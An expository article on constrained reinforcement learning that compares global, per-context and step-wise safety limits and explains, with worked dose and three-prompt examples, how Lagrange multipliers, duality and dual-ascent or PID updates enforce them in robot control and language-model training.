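# Global versus state-wise safety constraints and context-dependent Lagrange multipliers

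## What kinds of safety limit are there, and what does a Lagrange multiplier do?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from experience to collect as much reward as possible. Designers often measure harm separately, as a cost, and limit that cost instead of mixing harm into the reward. The limit may apply to the average cost over everything the agent could face or to the cost in each situation separately, and the two rules lead to different agents. To find the best behaviour under either rule, researchers mostly use Lagrange multipliers, numbers that set how heavily cost counts against reward. A limit on the average uses one multiplier for all situations, while a limit in each situation usually uses a multiplier that varies with the situation.

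### The decision problem

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each time step t, the agent is in a state s_t, picks an action a_t and receives a reward r(s_t, a_t). The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The first state is drawn from a starting distribution ρ. The agent picks its actions using a rule called a policy, π, which may itself be random. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward. Many versions discount rewards by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay.

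A constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with an added cost c(s_t, a_t) and a limit d on that cost. The standard treatment is Eitan Altman's 1999 book, which uses linear programming and Lagrange multipliers.

When a language model answers a prompt, the run can be a single step, in which the prompt x is the state and the whole response y is the action. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses this setup, with a distribution over prompts, a reward model r(x, y) for helpfulness and a cost model c(x, y) for harm. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) instead treats each token as an action, so a single response is a run of many steps.

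### What a limit averages over

C is the total cost a run incurs, C = Σ γᵗ c(s_t, a_t), and V(x) is the expected value of C over runs that begin in context x, where a context is a starting state or a prompt. Cost can vary between contexts, by chance between runs from the same context, and between the steps of one run. The main kinds of limit differ in whether low costs can offset high ones across contexts, across runs, or across steps.

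| Limit | Condition | What can offset a high cost |
|---|---|---|
| Global | average of V(x) over x from ρ is at most d | other contexts, luckier runs, other steps |
| Per-context | V(x) ≤ d for every x that ρ can produce | luckier runs, other steps |
| Almost-sure | C ≤ d with probability one | other steps |
| Step-wise | c(s_t, a_t) ≤ w at every t, with probability one | nothing |

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven formulations and divides them by whether they use an expectation or require safety with probability one. The per-context limit is not among the seven.

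For the same d, a limit on total cost that holds with probability one implies the per-context limit, which in turn implies the global limit. If C ≤ d with probability one, the same holds among the runs that start in any particular context, so their mean cost V(x) is at most d. Averaging V(x) over contexts then gives the global limit. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) proves that the per-context limit implies the global one when every starting state is feasible, meaning that at least one policy can meet the limit from there.

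A stricter limit leaves fewer policies to choose from, so the best attainable reward can only fall or stay the same as the limit tightens from global to almost-sure. Ma and colleagues, however, state a theorem that the per-context optimum earns at least as much reward as the global one. If every starting state is feasible, this can hold only if the two rewards are equal. The higher rewards in their experiments would then reflect how close each algorithm came to its own optimum.

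Neither implication in the chain holds in reverse. Suppose contexts A and B are equally likely and d = 1. A policy that incurs cost 0 in A and cost 2 in B averages 1, so it meets the global limit but breaks the per-context limit in B. A policy that chooses between an action of cost 0 and an action of cost 2 with equal probability in both contexts has V(A) = V(B) = 1, so it meets the per-context limit, but half of its runs cost 2, which is more than d.

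In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) use the term "safety compensation" for what happens when very safe responses offset unsafe ones. In their example, the limit is zero and a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which is within the limit, but the second response is unsafe. They found the same pattern in a trained model whose average cost was already under the threshold while nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training against the average limit did not make it safer.

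How far compensation can go depends on whether cost can be negative. Wachi and colleagues assume costs between 0 and 1. If cost is never negative, V(x) cannot exceed d divided by the probability of x. This bound is weak, since a prompt that makes up one percent of the traffic can still incur up to a hundred times the limit. At d = 0, all the limits in the chain become equivalent, because a non-negative quantity with mean zero is zero with probability one. Neither result holds for cost models that give very safe responses large negative scores, as in the example of −10 and 5.

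Sometimes the designer wants a low value in one case to offset a high value in another. *LACONIC* (2026) limits the average length of a language model's responses and deliberately does not cap each one, since an olympiad problem needs more tokens than simple arithmetic. Tokens saved on one prompt offset tokens spent on another, but it is much harder to see how extra caution towards one user makes up for harm to a different one.

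### Luck and time

Averaging over luck hides a different failure. Under an expected-cost limit, as *SteinGate* (2026) points out, a policy can balance rare catastrophic runs against a large number of safe ones. The problem arises even in a one-step decision within a single context, and Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, illustrate it with drug doses. In their model the toxicity of a dose is g · (m + ξ), where g is the strength of the dose on a scale from 0 to 1, m is the patient's mean toxicity at full dose and ξ is noise. A stronger dose therefore raises both the mean and the spread. They require that toxicity stay below a threshold τ with probability at least 1 − δ for each patient, and they show that this condition is enough:

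g · (m + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ,

where κ bounds the spread of the noise.

Suppose m = κ = τ = 1 and δ = 0.05. A limit on expected toxicity allows the full dose, but at that dose symmetric noise takes the patient past the threshold about half the time. The condition above allows only 29 percent of the full dose. It is this strict partly because the shape of the noise is unknown. If the noise were known to be normal with standard deviation 1, about 38 percent would be allowed.

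A requirement of this form, which tolerates a small probability δ of failure, is a chance constraint. It relaxes the almost-sure limit, but it does not fit into the chain, because it puts no bound on how bad the tolerated failures are. An expected-cost limit can nevertheless enforce one. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each unsafe step in a run of T + 1 steps costs 1 − δ/(T + 1), each safe step earns a credit of δ/(T + 1), and the expected total must not exceed zero. A run with N unsafe steps then has total cost N − δ. So the limit keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below δ, and the probability of one or more unsafe steps can be no larger than that number. (With discounting, the guarantee loosens by an amount that vanishes as γ approaches 1.)

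The converse does not hold, because a chance constraint does not limit how long an unsafe run stays unsafe. If a run is unsafe at every step with probability δ and otherwise safe, it satisfies the chance constraint, but the expected number of unsafe steps is δ(T + 1). A chance constraint also does not protect each context when the starting state is random. At δ = 0.01, a context that occurs in one run in a hundred can be unsafe every time.

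*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of learning, every policy the agent executes during learning keeps its expected cost under d. Individual runs may still exceed d because this high-probability guarantee covers only expected cost.

A policy can stay within a limit on total cost over a whole run and still take isolated unsafe actions. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to prevent this by checking each action before the agent executes it. In general, a step limit w and a total limit d do not imply each other. Suppose a run has ten undiscounted steps, with w = 1 and d = 5. A cost of 1 at every step satisfies w but adds up to 10, which exceeds d. If one step has a cost of 4 and the other nine have a cost of 0, the run satisfies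 d but violates w.

*MDPO* (2026) states that the step limit implies the total limit when w is no larger than (1 − γ)d, because w + γw + γ²w + … equals w/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and d = 25, that means a step limit of 0.25, which is severe if a single mishap has a cost of 1. A step limit that can change during the run is more flexible. Wachi and colleagues show that an almost-sure limit on total cost is equivalent to a step-wise limit that equals the remaining budget at each step. Their proof requires nonnegative costs, because a negative cost could bring the total back under the limit after it had been exceeded.

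### Two meanings of "state-wise"

The literature uses "state-wise" in two senses, and it is rarely clear from a paper's title which one is meant. For Ma and colleagues, it means V(s) ≤ d for each feasible starting state s. This is the per-context limit, and it still applies to a total over time, averaged over chance outcomes. In the survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), it means a hard limit at every step. The survey's examples are a car that must not collide and a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass stands on a stable surface. A robot that occasionally drops a glass could satisfy the first definition if d is far enough above zero, but not the second.

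The two senses coincide in one special case, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*. They start from a condition that must hold at every step, assign cost 1 to each step that breaks it and cost 0 to every other step, and require the discounted total from each starting state to be at most zero. Since no cost is negative, the total can be zero only if no step breaks the condition, so a per-context limit with d = 0 is equivalent to a step-wise limit.

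### The multiplier as a price

A problem with one variable shows what a Lagrange multiplier does. Suppose a doctor chooses a dose a ≥ 0 with benefit 6a − a²/2 and toxicity a, this time without noise. With no limit, the best dose is 6 and its benefit is 18. With a toxicity limit of d = 2, the best dose is 2 and its benefit is 10.

The Lagrangian replaces the limit with a charge. For a multiplier λ ≥ 0 it is

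L(a, λ) = 6a − a²/2 − λ(a − 2).

L subtracts λ for each unit of toxicity above 2 and adds λ for each unit below it. The dose that maximises L is 6 − λ, or zero if λ exceeds 6. This dose is 5 when λ = 1, which is too high, and 1 when λ = 5, which is lower than necessary. When λ = 4, it is exactly 2, so a doctor who maximises L meets the limit without having to impose it separately.

To find that multiplier without knowing the answer in advance, write g(λ) for the largest value of L over all doses. For λ up to 6, this is (6 − λ)²/2 + 2λ. When a dose meets the limit, the amount L subtracts from its benefit is zero or negative, so L is at least the benefit. Therefore g(λ) can never fall below the best permitted benefit. This is called weak duality, and it holds for every problem. The dual problem is to choose the λ that makes the upper bound g(λ) as low as possible. For example, g(1) = 14.5,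 g(5) = 10.5 and g(4) = 10. The lowest bound is 10, which equals the best permitted benefit, so strong duality holds here. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, state the same results for minimisation, where the signs flip and the dual problem becomes a maximisation.

The dual problem is useful because it often has very few variables. For a language model with one limit on average cost, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* turns a search over all policies into a search over the single number λ. Dual ascent, a common method for this search, raises the multiplier while the constraint is violated and lowers it while there is slack. In the dose example, if λ starts at 1 and each step adds half of the excess toxicity, λ takes the values 1, 2.5, 3.25 and 3.625 as it approaches 4.

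At the optimum, λ is the benefit gained per unit by which the limit loosens. If the limit rises from 2 to 2.1, the best benefit rises from 10 to 10.395, or close to 4 per unit. This rate holds only for small changes. Loosening the limit by a full unit gains 3.5, because λ falls from 4 to 3 along the way.

When d = 8, the best dose is 6 even without the limit, so loosening the limit would gain nothing and the multiplier is zero. This is an example of complementary slackness, the rule that an optimal multiplier is zero wherever its constraint has slack. *CAPO* (2026), a method that rewrites an AI agent's system prompt under several limits at once, keeps one multiplier for each limit, and at a solution a positive multiplier means that its limit binds. But the multiplier can be zero even when a limit has no slack, as at d = 6, where the doctor uses the whole allowance.

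Strong duality can fail when the choices are discrete. Suppose the drug comes as a single tablet with benefit 10 and toxicity 4, and the limit is 2. The doctor must withhold it, for a benefit of 0. But g(λ) is now the larger of 2λ and 10 − 2λ, and its lowest value is 5, at λ = 2.5. The gap closes if the limit applies to expected toxicity and the doctor may decide at random, because a tablet given half the time has expected benefit 5 and expected toxicity 2. Policies in a constrained Markov decision process can also randomize, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes explicit, which helps explain why limits on expected cost leave no duality gap there. Randomizing doesn't help with an almost-sure limit, because every patient who takes the tablet still suffers a toxicity of 4.

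For convex problems, the usual guarantee of strong duality is Slater's condition, which requires that some choice meet the limit with room to spare. In the first dose example, a dose of zero meets this requirement. The condition also guarantees that a finite optimal multiplier exists, and without it there may be none. Suppose the benefit of a dose a is a and its toxicity is a². Under a limit d, the best dose is √d and the multiplier is 1/(2√d), which is 5 at d = 0.01 and 50 at d = 0.0001. At d = 0 no choice has room to spare, and under any finite multiplier the doctor still prescribes a little. A rule that forbids all harm fails Slater's condition whenever the measured harm cannot be negative, but a finite multiplier can still be enough. For example, with toxicity a and benefit 6a − a²/2, a multiplier of 6 enforces a limit of zero.

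## Why does a limit on expected total cost give the same weight in every state?

Let J_r(π) be a policy's expected total reward and J_c(π) its expected total cost, which a global limit keeps at or below d. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

Both totals are sums over the same steps, so they combine into one:

L(π, λ) = E[Σ γᵗ (r(s_t, a_t) − λc(s_t, a_t))] + λd.

The term λd is the same for every policy, so for a given λ, maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with r − λc as the reward. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) uses this identity to apply standard learning algorithms without special machinery for constraints.

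The weight is the same in every state because the limit applies to a single number, the expected total cost. The multiplier λ scales that number, and because expectation is linear, this is the same as multiplying the cost at every state, action and step by λ. With several global limits, each multiplier is still constant across states.

The derivation assumes that rewards and costs share a discount factor. If a designer discounts rewards but not costs, the weight on cost depends on time, though still not on the state. A cost at step t then has weight λ/γᵗ relative to a reward at the same step. With γ = 0.99, this weight is 2.7 times as large at step 100 as at the start.

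### Three prompts and one price

Suppose a language model receives three prompts, A, B and C, equally often. It can give a full answer or refuse, and a refusal has reward 0 and cost 0. The limit on mean cost is d = 1.5.

| Prompt | Reward of full answer | Cost of full answer | Reward per unit of cost | r − 1.5c | Best probability of answering | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 | 8.5 | 1 | 1 |
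| B | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| C | 12 | 3 | 4 | 7.5 | 1 | 3 |

Answering everything has a mean cost of 2.67, which exceeds the limit. B gives the least reward per unit of cost, so it is the best one to refuse. Refusing B every time lowers the mean cost to 1.33, which leaves just enough room under the limit to answer B one time in eight. The mean reward is then (10 + 0.75 + 12)/3 = 7.58. A slightly looser limit would let the model answer B slightly more often, adding 1.5 units of reward per extra unit of cost, so λ = 1.5.

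The upper bound from weak duality confirms that no policy does better. At λ = 1.5, the highest possible mean of r − 1.5c is (8.5 + 0 + 7.5)/3 = 5.33, and adding λd = 2.25 gives 7.58 again.

If the exchange rates were unequal, the policy could get more reward at the same mean cost. For example, a policy that always answers A and answers B and C half the time each also has a mean cost of exactly 1.5, but its mean reward is only 6.33. Moving 1.5 units of cost from B to C loses 2.25 units of reward on B and gains 6 on C, which brings the policy to the optimum. A global limit permits every such trade, and one is available whenever adding a unit of cost in one context gains more reward than removing a unit in another loses.

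A constant weight can still produce different behaviour in different states. The model always answers A and nearly always refuses B, although it applies the same weight to both. In a problem with many steps, the agent compares actions by their expected future reward minus λ times their expected future cost. A robot can therefore move slowly past a fragile object and quickly across an empty floor under the same λ, because moving fast has a higher expected cost near the object.

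The weight also doesn't depend on who bears the cost. C incurs a cost of 3, twice the limit. A stays 0.5 below the limit and B stays 1 below it, which together offset C's excess of 1.5. Two thirds of that offset comes from people who sent B and mostly received refusals. Safety compensation therefore occurs here even though no cost is negative.

The fixed weight also depends on how common each context is. Suppose C makes up 60 percent of prompts and A and B 20 percent each. Always answering A uses 0.2 of the allowance. The remaining 1.3 is best used on C, where it lets the model answer 72 percent of requests. The model now refuses B every time, and λ rises to 4, the extra reward from C if the allowance grew by one unit. If A instead makes up 90 percent of prompts and B and C 5 percent each, answering everything has a mean cost of only 1.25, so λ = 0 and the model always answers B.

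B's reward and cost are the same in all three cases, but whether the model answers it depends on what other people ask. A policy tuned to one mix of prompts can therefore break the limit on another. For example, the policy in the table would have a mean cost of 2.1 if C made up 60 percent of the prompts.

### Why there is no duality gap

With three prompts and a single step, mean reward and mean cost are linear in the probabilities of answering, so strong duality is expected. With several steps, they are no longer linear. Suppose a robot has to open two gates in turn to reach a reward of 1, and can give up at either one. If it opens the first with probability p and the second with probability q, its expected reward is pq. Always opening earns 1 and always giving up earns 0, but the policy halfway between them, p = q = 0.5, earns only 0.25. A concave function would be at least 0.5 there. Expected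 reward is therefore not concave in the policy, so the usual theorem for convex problems does not apply.

The remedy is to describe a policy by where it takes the agent. The occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(s_t = s, a_t = a).

Expected total reward is the sum of μ(s, a)r(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. Expected total cost has the same form, so both are linear in μ. The set of occupancy measures that policies can produce is convex, so a mixture of two of them is also the occupancy measure of some policy.

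In the gate example, if the robot tosses a coin at the start and then either opens both gates or gives up, it earns 0.5 on average. It opens the first gate in half of its runs and always opens the second gate when it reaches it. The single policy with the same occupancy therefore has p = 0.5 and q = 1, and it also earns 0.5. Averaging action probabilities gate by gate gave the wrong policy because it didn't account for how often the robot reaches the second gate.

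Paternain and colleagues turn this into a proof. Let P(d) be the best expected reward under the limit d. If we mix the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits half and half, the mixture's cost is at most the average of the two limits, and its reward is the average of the two rewards. The best reward at the average limit is at least that high, so P is concave. A concave curve has a straight line that touches it at d and lies on or above it everywhere else, and the slope of that line is λ. No policy has a reward above the line at its cost, so the constrained optimum attains the highest value of J_r − λJ_c.

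For the three equally likely prompts, P is piecewise linear, with slopes of 10, 4, 1.5 and then 0. The theorem requires bounded rewards and Slater's condition, which holds here because refusing every prompt has a cost of 0, below the limit of 1.5.

A neural network cannot represent every policy, so the occupancy measures of the policies it can represent may not form a convex set. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can approximate any policy to within ε in every state, the dual value falls short of the true optimum by at most ε/(1 − γ) times a constant that grows with the multiplier. They add that this guarantee may not apply to common practice, because many networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of an action distribution and so cannot approximate arbitrary distributions.

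*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from the theorem that a constrained problem is no harder than an ordinary one, apart from the search for λ. However, λ alone may not identify the policy, because at λ = 1.5 every probability of answering B gives the same score.

### Finding the multiplier

Choosing λ by hand is difficult. Paternain and colleagues write that tuning such weights "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself", because the weight has no simple relation to the cost of the resulting policy. In the three-prompt example, no weight reliably gives a mean cost of 1.5. Every weight between 1.5 and 4 produces the same policy, with a mean cost of 1.33, and a weight just below 1.5 raises the mean cost to 2.67.

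Dual ascent adjusts the weight automatically. After each round of policy training, it measures the mean cost and sets

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)),

where η is the step size. Suppose the model always uses the best policy for the current λ and refuses when it is indifferent. With η = 0.6 and a start at 0, λ moves to 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1. There the model refuses B, so the mean cost is below the limit and λ falls by 0.1 per update until it reaches 1.4. The model then answers B again, and λ jumps back to 2.1. The cycle lasts eight updates, and the model answers B in one of them.

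One in eight is exactly the optimal probability. Over the cycle, the mean cost is 1.5 and the mean reward is 7.58, but no single policy in the cycle is optimal. Seven of them stay below the cost limit, and the eighth exceeds it by a wide margin.

A larger step makes even the average worse. With η = 4, the first update takes λ from 0 to 4.67, where the model refuses C as well as B and the mean reward falls to 3.33. The next update returns λ to 0, so the model alternates between answering everything and answering only A, for an average reward of 6.33. The convergence theorem of Paternain and colleagues has the same trade-off, since a larger η lowers the bound on the number of updates but widens the region around the optimum where the method ends up.

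The researchers tested dual ascent in a grid world where an agent must cross one of two bridges to reach a goal. The shorter route uses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99 percent probability. When they computed the exact best policy for each λ, the duality gap effectively vanished. When they instead took a single policy-gradient step for each λ, the gap closed more slowly. The agent learned to take the safe bridge in both cases.

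Most deep reinforcement learning uses the version that needs less computation and updates the policy and the multiplier in alternation. Guarantees for such primal-dual methods typically cover a mixture of the policies from training, a mixture that Lu and Lin (2026) call impractical in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. They prove stronger guarantees for the last policy with an algorithm that adds a reward for randomness, known as entropy regularisation, and also regularises the multiplier. In the three-prompt example, an entropy weight of 0.1 removes the jump, so the probability of answering B changes smoothly with λ and equals one in eight at about λ = 1.55.

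A single multiplier is still standard. *SGPC* (2026) describes the usual method: one network estimates future reward, another estimates future cost, and the policy maximises the reward estimate minus λ times the cost estimate, averaged over states. Applying this method to the common algorithms SAC, TD3 and PPO gives SAC-Lag, TD3-Lag and PPO-Lag. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that adding the constraint to PPO or SAC this way takes few code changes. Safe RLHF, a training method for language models, also uses the same multiplier for every prompt.

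### Why the multiplier lags and oscillates

In the cycle above, the policy responded to each new λ at once, but a neural network takes many updates to respond. λ keeps rising while the mean cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling, so λ peaks when the cost returns to the limit. By then the weight is too high, so the cost falls well below the limit and λ slowly decreases. λ reaches its lowest point just as the cost rises back to the limit, when the policy most needs a high weight.

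*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) analyses this as a problem in control engineering. The violation determines how fast λ changes, and λ determines how fast the policy changes, so the violation acts on the policy much as a spring acts on a weight. Without enough damping, λ and the policy oscillate. Convergence proofs usually avoid this oscillation by assuming that λ changes much more slowly than the policy, but then the policy may violate the limit for many updates before the penalty takes full effect.

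Dual ascent is what engineers call integral control, because λ is a running sum of past violations. Stooke and colleagues added two terms:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D).

Here Δ is the current excess of cost over the limit, I is the running sum of past excesses, kept at or above zero, and D is the latest increase in cost, or zero if cost fell. The proportional term K_P Δ responds to a violation immediately and disappears with it, which damps the swings. The derivative term K_D D can raise the weight before the cost reaches the limit. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives dual ascent again.

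They tested the method, named PID after its three terms, in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move to goals among hazards. Plain dual ascent oscillated or overshot in most of the environments. Raising its learning rate eventually removed the swings in cost, but λ then jumped between extremes and returns were lower. Adding the proportional term reduced violations over a wide range of learning rates and kept returns high. In one of the harder tasks, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

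Stooke and colleagues also addressed how λ depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but multiplies the optimal λ by ten, so settings that work for one reward scale fail for another. To fix this, they rescaled the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient, and training then ran almost identically when reward scales differed by a factor of 100.

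Later comparisons were less favourable to PID. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and a standard Lagrangian method, TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. In one car navigation task, PID had a lower mean cost (13.7 against 16.7), but the worst one percent of its runs had costs of at least 83, compared with 64 for TRPO-Lagrangian. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the successor to Safety Gym, warns that PID, though meant to reduce oscillation, can make the multiplier oscillate if the proportional gain is large and adjust slowly if the gain is small.

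In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of λ matters. They trained a simple simulated robot on four navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, using about 25 fixed values of λ for each task and ten random seeds. The best fixed value differed between tasks, and returns fell quickly when λ was above it. Dual ascent matched the best fixed value on two tasks and beat it on the other two.

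In theory, dual ascent should not beat the best fixed weight, because solving the unconstrained problem with the right λ attains the constrained optimum, so the gap must come from learning. Spoor and colleagues observed that starting λ near zero lets the agent pursue reward first and correct its costs afterwards, while a fixed weight makes it cautious from the start. Training had also not fully converged on one of the two tasks.

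They then compared dual ascent with a PID controller whose derivative term they set to zero. The shares below count the time steps over the limit after the agent first reached it.

| Task | Best return, dual ascent | Best return, PID | Steps over the limit, dual ascent | Steps over the limit, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 47.82 | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | limit never reached | 47.3% | limit never reached |
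| Button | 5.23 | 4.17 | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 3.63 | 20.8% | 2.2% |

PID made λ smoother on all four tasks but made the agent safer on only two. Since Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting of the gains, the table is better evidence that PID needs tuning for each task than that it performs badly. They also found that return rose almost linearly with the cost limit, which may help explain the sensitivity to λ. Where the relationship is linear, the same λ is optimal for every limit, and a small error in either direction moves the policy to one end of that range, as happens with B around λ = 1.5.

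Newer controllers address the same delay. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, use active disturbance rejection control, a technique that includes dual ascent and PID as special cases. They report 74 percent fewer violations in the best case.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, leave the slow multiplier in place and add a fast correction to it. If g is the amount by which mean cost exceeds the limit, their policy update uses the weight

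λ_eff = λ + α · max(0, g)/‖∇g‖²,

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. ∇g is the gradient of the violation with respect to the network's parameters, and α, between 0 and 1, sets roughly what fraction of the violation the correction should remove. Where cost responds strongly to a change in the parameters, a small push is enough, and a larger one would overshoot. With α = 0.3 and a violation of 5, the correction adds 0.375 to the weight if the gradient has length 2 but only 0.015 if it has length 10. The correction is zero whenever the policy meets the limit, so it does not move the solutions of the original problem.

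On all nine robot tasks, with a cost limit of 25, CSPO returned to safety faster than PPO-Lag after a violation. In one navigation task, it took an average of 3.1 rounds of training, compared with 7.1 for PPO-Lag and 6.5 for PID. In a walking task, it took 5.2 rounds, compared with 14.0 for PPO-Lag and 8.9 for PID. But APPO, a method with a simpler quadratic penalty, recovered faster than CSPO on three of the nine tasks. CSPO also had more violations than PPO-Lag on one task, 104 compared with 83, even though it recovered faster.

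The conference abstract of *CSPO* gives an average improvement of 15.6 percent in return under the constraint. The gains were clearest in navigation. On one navigation task, CSPO had a return of 23.8, compared with 21.8 for PPO-Lag and 6.4 for PID. PID's low return is consistent with its failure on the Goal task in the study by Spoor and colleagues. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, PID had a higher return than CSPO, about 2,798 compared with about 2,008. PID's cost was also higher, at 24.2 compared with 15.5, but within the limit.

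All of these methods change λ over time, but at any moment they apply the same value to every state. Dual ascent and PID compute it from the mean cost of recent runs, which does not show where the cost arose. CSPO's correction is local only in that it depends on the network's current parameters, and Belouadah and colleagues keep their scaling factor fixed throughout each round of policy updates. If a robot collides only in narrow corridors, each collision raises the weight on cost equally in corridors and open rooms.

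## Why does a limit in every context give a multiplier that varies?

A per-context limit is a list of constraints, one for each starting state or prompt, and every constraint in a Lagrangian has its own multiplier. Let ρ(x) be the probability of context x and R(x) the expected total reward of runs that begin there. As before, V(x) is their expected total cost. The agent maximises the mean of R(x), subject to V(x) ≤ d for every x. With a multiplier ν(x) for each constraint, the Lagrangian is

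L(π, ν) = Σ ρ(x)R(x) − Σ ν(x)(V(x) − d),

where both sums run over contexts. The reward term weights each context by how often it occurs, but the cost term does not. Writing ν(x) = ρ(x)λ(x) puts the two on the same footing:

L(π, λ) = Σ ρ(x)[R(x) − λ(x)(V(x) − d)].

For a given λ(x), maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with r − λ(x)c as the reward, where x is the context where the run began. The only difference from the global case is that λ depends on x.

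The plain sum and the weighted sum have the same optimal policies, because V(x) ≤ d and ρ(x)(V(x) − d) ≤ 0 are the same condition whenever ρ(x) is positive. Multiplying a constraint by ρ(x) only divides its multiplier by ρ(x). Ma and colleagues prove the equivalence this way. They need it because an algorithm cannot sum over contexts it cannot list, but it can estimate a mean from the contexts it samples. Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) use both scalings in *Everywhere Learning*. They call λ(x) the multiplier and treat the product ρ(x)λ(x) as a second distribution over contexts, which concentrates where the limit is hardest to meet.

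### Three prompts, three prices

With single-step prompts, the answer to one prompt does not affect the others, so the model can maximise each bracket separately. Here is the solution for the three equally likely prompts when d = 1.5 applies to each.

| Prompt | Probability of answering | Expected cost | Expected reward | λ(x) | ν(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.375 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
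| C | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 4 | 1.33 |

A full answer to A has a cost of 1, which is below the limit of 1.5, so the model always gives it and λ(A) = 0. A full answer to B has a cost of 4, so the model can give it at most 1.5/4 of the time. The model would always answer B if the weight were below 6/4 = 1.5, and never if it were above. It answers some of the time only if both choices score equally, so λ(B) = 1.5. By the same reasoning, the model answers C half the time and λ(C) = 12/3 = 4.

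The mean reward is (10 + 2.25 + 6)/3 = 6.08. No policy within the limits does better, by weak duality. At these multipliers, the highest possible mean of r − λ(x)c is 10/3, all of it from A. Adding d times the mean multiplier, 2.75, gives an upper bound of 6.08.

A designer who ignored the scaling and used ν(B) = 0.5 as the weight on B's cost would get a model that always answers B, because 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4, which is positive.

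Each multiplier is the rate at which the mean reward over all prompts changes with small changes in that context's limit. If C's limit rises from 1.5 to 1.6, the model can answer C 53.3 percent of the time, and the expected reward on C rises by 0.4, or 4 per unit. The mean reward over all prompts rises by a third of that, or 1.33 per unit, which is ν(C). Tightening C's limit lowers both rewards at the same rates. Tightening A's limit to 1.4 does not change the reward.

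The multipliers also bound the effect of larger changes. Boero and colleagues prove a result which implies, for a maximisation problem, that if the limit in each context x changes by u(x), the best mean reward rises by at most Σ ν(x)u(x). For example, raising C's limit by 2 could add at most 8 to the reward on C. It actually adds 6, because the model then answers C every time and the rest of the allowance goes unused.

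### Why no single weight works

Suppose one weight w applied to all three prompts. The model would always answer a prompt whose reward per unit of cost exceeded w, and never answer one whose ratio was below w. It could answer a prompt only some of the time if the ratio equaled w, because answering and not answering would then score equally. The policy in the table answers B 37.5 percent of the time, which requires w = 1.5, and C half the time, which requires w = 4, so no single weight can produce it.

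A single weight can still keep the model within all three limits, but at a lower reward. With any weight below 4, the model always answers C, which puts it at twice the limit. At w = 4 it can answer C half the time, but it always refuses B, and the mean reward is 5.33 instead of 6.08.

Drawing the weight at random can sometimes produce answer rates that no single weight can. If the model draws a weight of 1, 3 or 5 for each request, with probabilities 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5, it answers A, B and C exactly as often as the table requires. This works only because C has more reward per unit of cost than B and the limit also lets the model answer C more often than B. If C's reward and cost both double, its reward per unit of cost is still 4, but the limit lets the model answer it only 25 percent of the time. Every weight low enough for the model to answer B also makes it answer C, so no random choice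 of weights can make it answer B 37.5 percent of the time and C only 25 percent.

### The reward lost through a stricter limit

The mean reward was 7.58 under the global limit. The per-prompt limit lowers it by 1.5, or 4.5 summed over the three prompts. Of that 4.5, 2.5 is lost because one unit of cost moves from C, where it adds 4 to the reward, to B, where it adds 1.5. The other 2 is lost because C can no longer use the half unit of allowance that A leaves over.

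Under the stricter limit, the model answers C half as often as before but B three times as often, because requests for C can no longer use up B's allowance.

A loss of this kind can occur in any constrained Markov decision process. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, show that the best reward under a global limit is at least the average of the best rewards from solving the problem for each starting state alone. The contrary theorem of Ma and colleagues rests on a faulty lemma. It states that minimising a jointly convex function over one variable leaves a concave function of the other, when in fact it leaves a convex one. (Minimising x² + y² over y leaves x².)

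### When the mix of prompts changes

Each prompt has its own optimization problem, so λ(x), unlike the global multiplier, does not depend on how common the prompt is. In the earlier example, the global multiplier changes across the three mixes of prompts.

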